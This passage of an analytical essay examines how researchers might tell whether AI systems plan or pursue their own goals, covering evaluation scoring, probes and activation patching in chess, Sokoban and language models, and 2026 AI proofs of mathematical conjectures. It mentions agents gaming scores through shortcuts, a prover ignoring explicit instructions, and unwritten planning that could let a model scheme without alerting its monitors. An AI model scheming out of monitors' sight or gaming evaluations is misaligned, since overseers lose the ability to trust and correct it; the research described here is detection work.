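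The actions leave Claude's goals unclear. A model might do something unintended because it is the easiest way to finish an assigned task, because it has mistaken a real website for part of a test, or because training rewarded similar steps elsewhere. It might also be pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Each of these could leave the same entry in a website's log. To tell them apart, investigators could repeat the situation with a different task, or make it obvious that the site is real. If the model then stops taking the action, the action probably didn't serve a separate goal.

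### Obstacles in the middle of a long task

Long tasks are informative because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. An agent that regularly finishes 500-step tasks must therefore either make far fewer mistakes or repair many of them.

Repair alone doesn't require much planning. When the adaptive flip-graph program reaches a dead end, it follows a fixed rule and adds a multiplication, without identifying why it was stuck. Many language-model agents run inside software with similar rules, which might repeat a failed command or restart from a saved point. A response that fits the particular obstacle would suggest planning. For example, if a program can't open a file because it lacks permission, trying again is useless, but looking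 for another copy of the data might work.

Common ways of scoring agents can hide such behaviour. Lassiter and Bent describe a standard measure for agents that have to find their way to a place. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores

shortest possible distance / distance actually travelled

Suppose the shortest route is 20 steps. An agent that meets a blocked corridor, turns round and arrives after 40 steps scores 0.5 if the evaluators still compare it with the original route. An agent that wanders to the goal in 40 steps with nothing in its way gets the same score, although it never had to find a way round anything. Arghal and colleagues stopped each of their main maze runs at one and a half times the shortest distance, to exclude cases in which the model was stuck going back and forth. In a 20-step maze, that limit is 30 steps, so it would also stop the agent that needed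 40 to get round the blocked corridor.

A better test would block the route partway through and compare the rest of the journey with the best route still open. The evaluators would need to place the obstacle where the agent could not have prepared for it and record all its actions. Lassiter and Bent note that agents often use shortcuts to raise their scores and that evaluations seldom detect this. The record should also show any help from people, since an agent that gets past an obstacle after someone points out its mistake didn't find the way round by itself.

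## What the inside of a system can show about planning

A system's behaviour is often consistent with several explanations. An investigator with access to the system can rule some out by checking what information reaches it and looking for plans in its internal activity.

### The specification

The simplest internal evidence is the system's specification, which describes its inputs, its possible actions, the objective its designers set, and what it keeps in memory between runs. Reading it requires no experiment. Silver and colleagues provide this information for AlphaGo, and Fawzi and colleagues provide it for AlphaTensor.

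| | AlphaGo | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the networks | 48 or 49 grids of numbers, one number for each point on the board | The remaining tensor, the last few moves (usually seven) and the number of the current step |
| Actions | A legal move, or resignation | Three lists of numbers that make up one rank-one term |
| Objective | Win the game | Reach a tensor of zeros in as few steps as possible |
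| Kept from move to move | The part of the search tree below the move played | The part of the search tree below the move played |
| Kept from game to game | The trained networks, which stayed fixed during a match | The network, which finished games update during training |

AlphaGo's input grids record the colour of each stone, how many turns ago a player placed it, how many empty points its group touches, and a few tactical facts. None of them describes the opponent, so any planning AlphaGo did was about Go positions, and move 37 can't have been an attempt to unsettle Lee in particular. The program around the networks also managed the clock, but it followed rules its designers had set.

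AlphaTensor provides a harder test, because one version produced algorithms that seem to show knowledge of computer chips. Fawzi and colleagues added a reward for speed, measured by running each finished algorithm on a particular device. The algorithms for large matrices ran faster than Strassen's method applied twice. They used more additions than Strassen's, but the compiler, which translates the code for the device, could combine these operations efficiently. Algorithms that AlphaTensor found for a graphics processor did less well on Google's TPU, and vice versa.

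AlphaTensor's specification shows that it received no description of any device. Its only information about the hardware was the measured running time, which changed the score at the end of a game. AlphaTensor could therefore adapt to a chip without representing chips at all, but someone who saw only these algorithms might conclude that it had studied the hardware.

A specification limits what a system can plan about, but it doesn't show whether the system plans. It rules out very little for a language-model agent, because the agent can receive any text, run any command its tools accept, and save notes in files for later runs. To find out whether such an agent plans, researchers have to look at what its network computes.

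### How a probe and an intervention work

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier failed to identify a network's task from its weights alone. Activations are easier to interpret than weights because researchers can compare them with what the network is doing at the time.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. For example, they might record the activations while a network chooses its current move, and train the probe to predict the network's move two turns later. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain information about that later move. Researchers usually also train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network's activations. If that probe does equally well, the first probe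 may be computing the answer itself.

The network may not use the information that a probe finds, so researchers also intervene. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs that differ in some detail. They copy the activations at one place in the second run into the same place in the first, then let the first run finish. If the output changes, the activations at that place affected it. This can help settle whether an agent uses its world model when it chooses, which the theorem on world models left open.

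### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaGo did. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's policy network without the search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate.

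While the network was choosing the first move of such a sequence, a probe predicted the player's following move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Jenner and colleagues then patched the activations for the square where the later piece would land. The average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the patch, the largest effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

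The network therefore uses information about a move it hasn't yet made, at least in difficult puzzles chosen to require look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that it does, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

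Look-ahead inside the network doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer, but the final layers replaced it. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that look-ahead was still working in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to weaken the network's bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

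These puzzles show why an ordinary output is also poor evidence about planning. A spectator who saw Leela's network play a dull, safe move would have no reason to suspect that the network had found a winning sacrifice several layers earlier.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Leela's designers trained its policy network on moves that a tree search had favoured, so one might expect it to pick up some look-ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had no such help. It learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards, without being given a simulator or a search procedure. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

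Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it later and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether a box would leave the square and which way it would go. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that would not work. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the network used the time to improve a plan.

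For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. The network normally took the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to its activations on the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the first step of the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. Random patterns of similar strength did this about 30% of the time. Redirecting a box worked less often, 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

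This success may come partly from the push towards the first step. But in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the predictions for later squares also switched to the new route, which suggests that the intervention changed a plan and not just a single move. The network still solved the level, so it kept its goal and took a different route.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It could write a rhyming line by improvising until it reaches the last word and only then looking for a rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with planning, in which the model chooses the last word early and writes the rest of the line to lead up to it. Both methods may produce the same poem.

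Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such plans in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model then wrote a line comparing hunger to "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a line with a different structure, ending in "habit".

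Researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" to a language model's internal activity as it wrote 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may have improvised in the rest, or the method may have missed its plans.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why an intervention is necessary to test for planning. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but such a model needs no plan. By their definition, a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit.

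Their simplest test asks a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (learned numbers), reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Suppressing its features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom wrote the line to lead up to that rhyme.

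Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the clearest example of information that a model contains but doesn't use. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in large Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the next line used the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models instead took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

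*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models of various sizes. This may be compatible with Ma and Rui's result, though the two seem to conflict. Ma and Rui tested whether particular places in the network control the rhyme, and a model could choose words that prepare for a rhyme while taking the sound from the first line each time. Either way, a researcher using only probes would have concluded that all three model families had a plan at the line break.

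### A language model's map of a maze

Arghal and colleagues, who tested whether a language model would collect useless keys, also used probes to try to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The better of two kinds of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Its maps were blurred, but its best estimates of the positions of the model and the target were less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes.

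These maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58% would have been right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often heading for the target using an inaccurate map. But some of these moves could have matched the map by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good in an open maze.

Other probes predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before it reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before the model reasoned, they predicted all five moves in a sequence correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about a route, though most of it concerns the first few steps.

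The interventions were much less successful. Patching changed the model's choices only when Arghal and colleagues applied it to all layers at once, either at the map in the prompt or just before the answer. Patching had no effect when they applied it to a single layer at the places where the probes had found the map and the plan. So the study shows that the model contains a rough map and part of a route, but it leaves open whether they guide its moves.

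A failed intervention is also weak evidence that a network has no plan, because several parts may carry the same information. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the rhyme to a group of attention heads, components that move information between words. Replacing the output of up to three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five changed the rhyme 46% of the time. Researchers who stopped at three would have concluded that the heads didn't matter.

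### Plans that stay inside a closed world

The best of these studies show real planning, but it may still be closed-world planning. Chess has fixed rules, and each puzzle had a single winning line. The request to Claude for a couplet already implied that the lines should rhyme. Arghal and colleagues gave their model the whole maze, the four possible moves and the target.

The Sokoban network is slightly more open, because it had to learn from practice what a push does. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which it formed plans on boards with extra boxes, or with walls that appeared and disappeared. But people chose its moves and its goal, and it could always see the whole board. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

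To support a stronger conclusion, researchers would have to find representations of the system's wider situation that change its choices. For an agent working on a website, these might represent whether the site is real or part of a test, who could stop the task, or what resources exist that nobody mentioned. Detecting such representations with a probe would show very little on its own, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about tests, companies and websites, and it would be surprising if their activations contained nothing about them.

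An intervention would be more informative. Researchers could leave the text of the task unchanged and alter only the agent's internal representation that the site is real. If the agent then behaved differently, the representation would matter to its choices. The change in behavior might still come from a learned habit, such as acting more carefully whenever a site seems real. To find evidence of planning, researchers would have to show that the agent predicted a consequence and that its choice depended on that prediction.

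The Go program that can rent extra computing time illustrates this. Suppose researchers find that, before the program opens an account with a provider, its activations represent the extra search it could do and the better moves that would follow. They then remove the representation of better moves from the activations and change nothing else. If the program rents computers only to win, it should stop opening the account, as in the behavioural version of this test.

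No study described here has found anything like this. The researchers studied games, poems and mazes, where a network has little use for such a plan, so their results don't show that larger agents lack one. The methods are also limited. Lindsey and colleagues say theirs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

### Written reasoning

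Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal a plan. If an agent writes that it will rent a computer to improve its play, an investigator has little need to study its activations. But the text can also leave out steps or describe different ones from those the model used. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Inside the network, one path had estimated that the sum was near 92, another had computed that it ended in 5, and the model had combined the two.

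In that example the explanation came after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce it. Reasoning that a model writes beforehand is more useful evidence, because it becomes part of the input for what the model writes next. That reasoning can still be incomplete, since the choice of "rabbit" happened at a line break, where the model wrote no reasoning.

Written reasoning may also become less complete as models grow. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models did more planning without writing it down, though they planned only a short way ahead. They warn that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor it.

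Researchers can therefore learn more from a written plan than from the absence of one. If an agent writes down an intermediate goal that nobody gave it, researchers can edit that sentence and see whether the agent's later actions change, just as they would with activations. If the text contains no such goal, the agent may have had none, or it may have worked towards one without writing it down. The more a model can do without writing, the weaker the evidence that a goal missing from the text was also missing from the model.

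## Mathematical discoveries by general-purpose models

Unlike AlphaGo, general-purpose language models can work in many domains. They can read any text and write programs, and in 2026 they began to solve famous problems in mathematics. This makes them the hardest case for the claim that novel results are weak evidence of agency.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart give n − 1 pairs on a line and about 2n in a square grid. Erdős found a rescaled grid with about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed number greater than 1.

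OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is about 1.2 when n is a million, but it grows without limit as n increases.

The construction treats points as complex numbers, a + bi. In Erdős's grid, a and b are whole numbers. The model used richer number systems, called number fields, which can contain many numbers of absolute value 1. Adding such a number to a point moves it by one unit, so each one can produce many unit distances. While Erdős used more and more primes in a single number system, the model used a fixed set of primes in an endless sequence of number systems of increasing degree, a measure of their complexity.

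Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof. Apart from a factor of 2, a number system of degree 2f gives at most A^f points and at least B^f unit distances, where A and B stay the same and B is larger than A. The exponent is then at least

log(B^f) / log(A^f) = log B / log A

which is above 1 however large f becomes. If A were 100 and B were 110, it would be about 1.02. One explicit choice in the paper exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, which is still enough to refute the conjecture.

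People had good reasons to miss this. Sawin explains that if the number system stays fixed while the grid grows, every system gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that a more complex one would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but calls that "a very scary dynamic". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, adds that a person would have needed to know the right part of number theory and spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to.

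### Luck or insight

The mathematician W. T. Gowers misheard the news at first and thought the model had proved the conjecture. Learning that it was a counterexample came as a relief, because a computer might find one "by trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky". Gowers doesn't claim that this is what happened, but suggests a way to think about it. The difficulty of a proof is roughly

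2^k + t

where k is the number of bits of hints that an expert would need, and t is the time the expert would then take to work out the rest. A search can do without hints by trying them all. With 10 bits it has 1,024 sequences of hints to try, and with 40 bits it has more than a trillion.

Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs few bits of information. "Look for a counterexample" might be a single bit, though a surprising one. If so, a model with an encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics could find the proof by persistent search, without much foresight. The result would then be weaker evidence of planning than its fame suggests.

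The model's written reasoning supports a more generous view. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, reports that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample. It went through ideas from many areas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Unlike the theorem alone, the reasoning shows a choice between proving and disproving, many abandoned routes, and an intermediate aim that the model pursued to the end. That is planning within mathematics, though it may look tidier than it was because OpenAI published only an abridged version of the reasoning.

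A later counterexample is also evidence against luck. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map made of polynomials can be reversed. A computer can easily check the counterexample, as it can a matrix multiplication scheme, but easy checking doesn't always make blind search practical. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that brute force was "highly unlikely" to have found it.

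### Nine problems from DeepMind

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a quite different system from the same month, DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which writes proofs in Lean. It receives a file containing a problem statement, with the word "sorry" in place of a proof. Markers show which parts of the file it may change.

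Several copies of Gemini, Google's language model, edit the proof, and Lean reports the errors after each attempt. Unfinished proofs go into a shared pool, where a cheaper model ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty. A formula related to AlphaGo's selection rule is then used to choose which ones to develop. The copies can also pass smaller gaps to AlphaProof, a program that DeepMind trained to prove competition-level theorems. DeepMind ran the system on 353 Erdős problems and solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each.

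OpenAI's model had no special training for mathematics and no program around it to search through proof strategies. Lijie Chen ran the model and two colleagues checked the proof, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the writing with another AI tool.

| | OpenAI's model | AlphaProof Nexus |
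|---|---|---|
| Statement | People chose it from Erdős's problems | People chose it and wrote it in Lean |
| Proof or disproof | The model decided | The system decided, where the file left the answer open |
| Checking | Mathematicians read the proof | Lean checked the proof, and experts checked the statement |
| Methods and lemmas | The model found them | The system found them |
| Division of labour | One model, in one attempt | Designers set up the provers, the raters and the shared pool |

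In solving one of the nine problems, the system came up with intermediate claims of its own. The problem concerned the sums formed by adding a whole number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether these sums always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers as one counts upwards. In an attempt that Tsoukalas and colleagues reproduce, AlphaProof proved three smaller claims but failed on the main one. Gemini wrote that this claim was "too monolithic" and split it up. One of the new pieces concerned powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide. AlphaProof then proved everything that remained, which showed that the answer was no.

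Gemini chose these intermediate goals after meeting an obstacle, which makes the log better evidence of planning than the finished theorem is. But the system's design encouraged it to split problems up. In many failed attempts, it put nearly all the difficulty into a single lemma that merely restated the problem, even when the researchers explicitly told it not to. A list of lemmas can therefore look like a plan without being progress toward a proof.

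### Could a reader tell them apart?

The original documents are easy to tell apart because OpenAI's proof was in English and DeepMind's were in Lean, but that difference is easy to remove. DeepMind's team wrote out some of its proofs in English, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit distance proof that has 14,831 lines and assumes two earlier results.

A reader given all ten proofs in the same format and without names could tell that the unit distance proof uses more advanced number theory, but not how many models worked on it or whether they shared a pool of attempts. DeepMind also tried a much simpler version of its system, in which copies of Gemini worked separately with only Lean to correct them. That version solved all nine problems too, though it cost more on the hardest ones. *h1* (2026) reports that another agent solved five of the nine. The same theorem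 can come from a coordinated search, from independent attempts or from a system built by other people.

General models can also outperform the specialised system. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, while AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9%. The two kinds of system also overlap. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* explains that the strongest systems that write proofs in English and the strongest that write them in Lean are usually both built around leading language models.

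AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine problems, and neither did the simple version with smaller models, so the proofs are evidence of a capable language model. We can infer less about the source of a new matrix multiplication scheme. But the proofs aren't much evidence of how the work was organised, or of any aim beyond the proof.

### Fixed statements and open methods

Liu (2026) argues in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that mathematical research differs from chess because it has "no fixed set of moves" and no guarantee that a solution exists. This is true of the ideas a system can try, since nobody gave OpenAI's model a list of number systems or told DeepMind's system which lemmas to prove.

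However, the rules of valid reasoning and the statement to prove are fixed. Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how anyone found it, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. The planning was therefore only partly open-world. The models found the relevant objects and intermediate goals, but people supplied the final goal and the standard for judging whether it had been reached.

People sometimes had to correct the final goal as well. Erdős's wording of two problems was ambiguous about the meaning of "density", and AlphaProof Nexus first solved both under an unintended reading. It solved them again after people amended the statements. Lean could confirm that each proof matched its statement, but it could not check what Erdős had meant.

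### A wrong turn at move one

Another Erdős problem shows particularly well how novelty can measure a human habit. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi considered primitive sets A whose members are all at least x, and conjectured that

Σ 1/(n log n) ≤ 1 + o(1)

where the sum covers every n in A, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to 0 as x grows.

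Liam Price, an amateur, gave this problem to ChatGPT and got a proof. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* quotes Tao as saying that those who had worked on it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He thought the problem was perhaps easier than expected and compared the obstacle to a mental block.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) turned the model's output into a general method. The method uses a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the current position. If every step goes from a number to one of its smaller divisors, the sequence can visit a primitive set at most once, since a second visit would mean that one member divides another. The probabilities of visiting the members therefore add up to at most 1, which explains how a limit of 1 can arise.

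The method also proves several other conjectures, yet researchers seem to have overlooked it since a 1935 paper by Erdős. A model of how number theorists approach such problems would have given this first step a very low probability, just as AlphaGo's policy network did for move 37. But the low probability reflects a habit that number theorists had learned from one another. A system that doesn't share the habit can take this step without unusual foresight, and a newcomer might too.

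The novelty was also partly Price's idea. A commenter reproduces Price's prompt in pr337h4m's forum thread, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. In it, Price told the model not to search the internet, asked for "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and repeated near the end that the argument might need creative elements. AlphaProof Nexus's raters also favoured novel attempts. People asked for something original in both cases, so the originality of the results is poor evidence that either system had decided to depart from tradition.

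Some results can also turn out to be less novel than they first seem. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, and Scientific American later reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting used recent ideas from the literature without citing them properly. Wood has the same concern about the unit distance proof. When people don't cite a related paper, readers usually assume they didn't know about it, but a language model may well have trained on it.

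### Records of larger efforts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from an internal model. The magazine Resident reports that people had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answered one problem, the release covers about 9% of them. Resident also reports that an average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and, according to Liu, revised another fourteen within days.

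The number of problems gives readers some idea of how many the model failed to solve. It also shows that the model began with problems people had posed. The release includes summaries of the model's reasoning for selected results, which are a better place to look for planning than the manuscripts, but they can't show how often the model followed a bad plan for three hours.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a smaller test, provides a cleaner success rate. It chose 68 open problems in advance and allowed $300 for each. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two, and four other models solved none. Further attempts and larger budgets produced a few more solutions. Some models can solve such problems, but most attempts still fail.

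The effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was much larger. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the flow can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, their combined time was 880,000 hours, or about a century.

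You can't tell from the theorem that more than one agent worked on it. The use of several agents means that the work was divided, but it doesn't show who divided it. If people wrote a program that handed out the tasks, the division is like the pool in AlphaProof Nexus. If some agents decided which lemmas were needed, assigned them to others and changed the plan when an approach failed, that would be much stronger evidence of planning. It also matters where the strategy came from, which is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

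In November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Someone who saw only the theorem might credit the whole strategy to Claude or to Alpöge. From this account, Alpöge seems to have chosen the general direction, and Claude seems to have done more of the planning later. A dated record of each suggestion would show when this changed.

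The length of the proof is a poor guide to how much planning it took. The Lean version has about 17 million lines, but a 76,000-line version proving the same theorem appeared five days later. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer.

### A discovery nobody announced

OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 contained a second important result that the company did not point out. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed it while reading the preprint.

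The result concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates such as AND and OR. It shows that any circuit that checks a list of n items for duplicates needs at least n(log n)^a gates, where a is a positive constant. If a were 0.1, with logarithms to base 2, this would be only about 35% more than n for a list of a million items. The bound is important because it grows faster than n, whereas earlier bounds on comparable problems for general circuits had grown only in proportion to n. Williams calls the question "almost a black hole for research from the early 1970s".

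The model clearly represented the bound well enough to use it, since the proof about matrix multiplication depends on it. The preprint shows that the model knew the bound completed the proof, but leaves open whether it knew that complexity theorists have wanted the bound for half a century.

The model may still have grasped the bound's importance. Its task was to find the exponent, and a paper normally emphasises the result that was originally sought. People may also have decided what to highlight. For the August results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model after it had found the arguments. Mathematicians also sometimes publish a lemma that turns out to matter more than the theorem.

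Researchers could test this by giving the same model the preprint in a fresh session and asking which of its results matter most, without mentioning circuits. If the model chose the bound, it could recognise the bound's importance but perhaps had no occasion to mention it before. If it repeatedly left the bound out, the original omission would look more like a gap in understanding. A system with the goal of advancing complexity theory for its own sake would have had a reason to draw attention to the bound, so the omission is evidence against such a goal. The evidence is slight, because Zamir isn't sure whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the bound either, and the people there presumably do have research goals.

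### Broad ability and independent goals

The breadth of these results is the strongest reason to read more into them. One model produced all the results in OpenAI's October release, which covered geometry, algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science. Shankar concludes from the unit distance proof alone that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. A narrow search is now a very poor explanation. Anyone who still thinks these models only follow a fixed procedure has to explain how that procedure led to using number fields on a question about points in the plane.

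But people supplied the problem in every case described here. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, says that people choose a few questions out of curiosity, while AI systems work through entire lists. OpenAI's announcement of the result also says that people choose the problems and decide what to pursue next.

That may change, and Gowers expects AI to become good at asking interesting questions soon. Models already find the statements of crucial lemmas within a proof, and *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Litt as saying that finding such statements is often much harder than proving them. In August, however, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or "posing interesting new conjectures" (quoted by Alberto).

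Even that would not show independent goals, because a model asked for a good conjecture is still carrying out a request. Better evidence would come from giving a model a budget to use freely and no assigned problem, then seeing whether it chose a question, returned to it in later sessions, and kept working on it when offered an easier one. Researchers would also have to check that its instructions had not asked for persistence and its training had not rewarded it.

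The ability to find intermediate goals is useful no matter who sets the final goal. These proofs therefore make it more likely that a model with its own goal could pursue it effectively, but they hardly change the probability that a model has such a goal.
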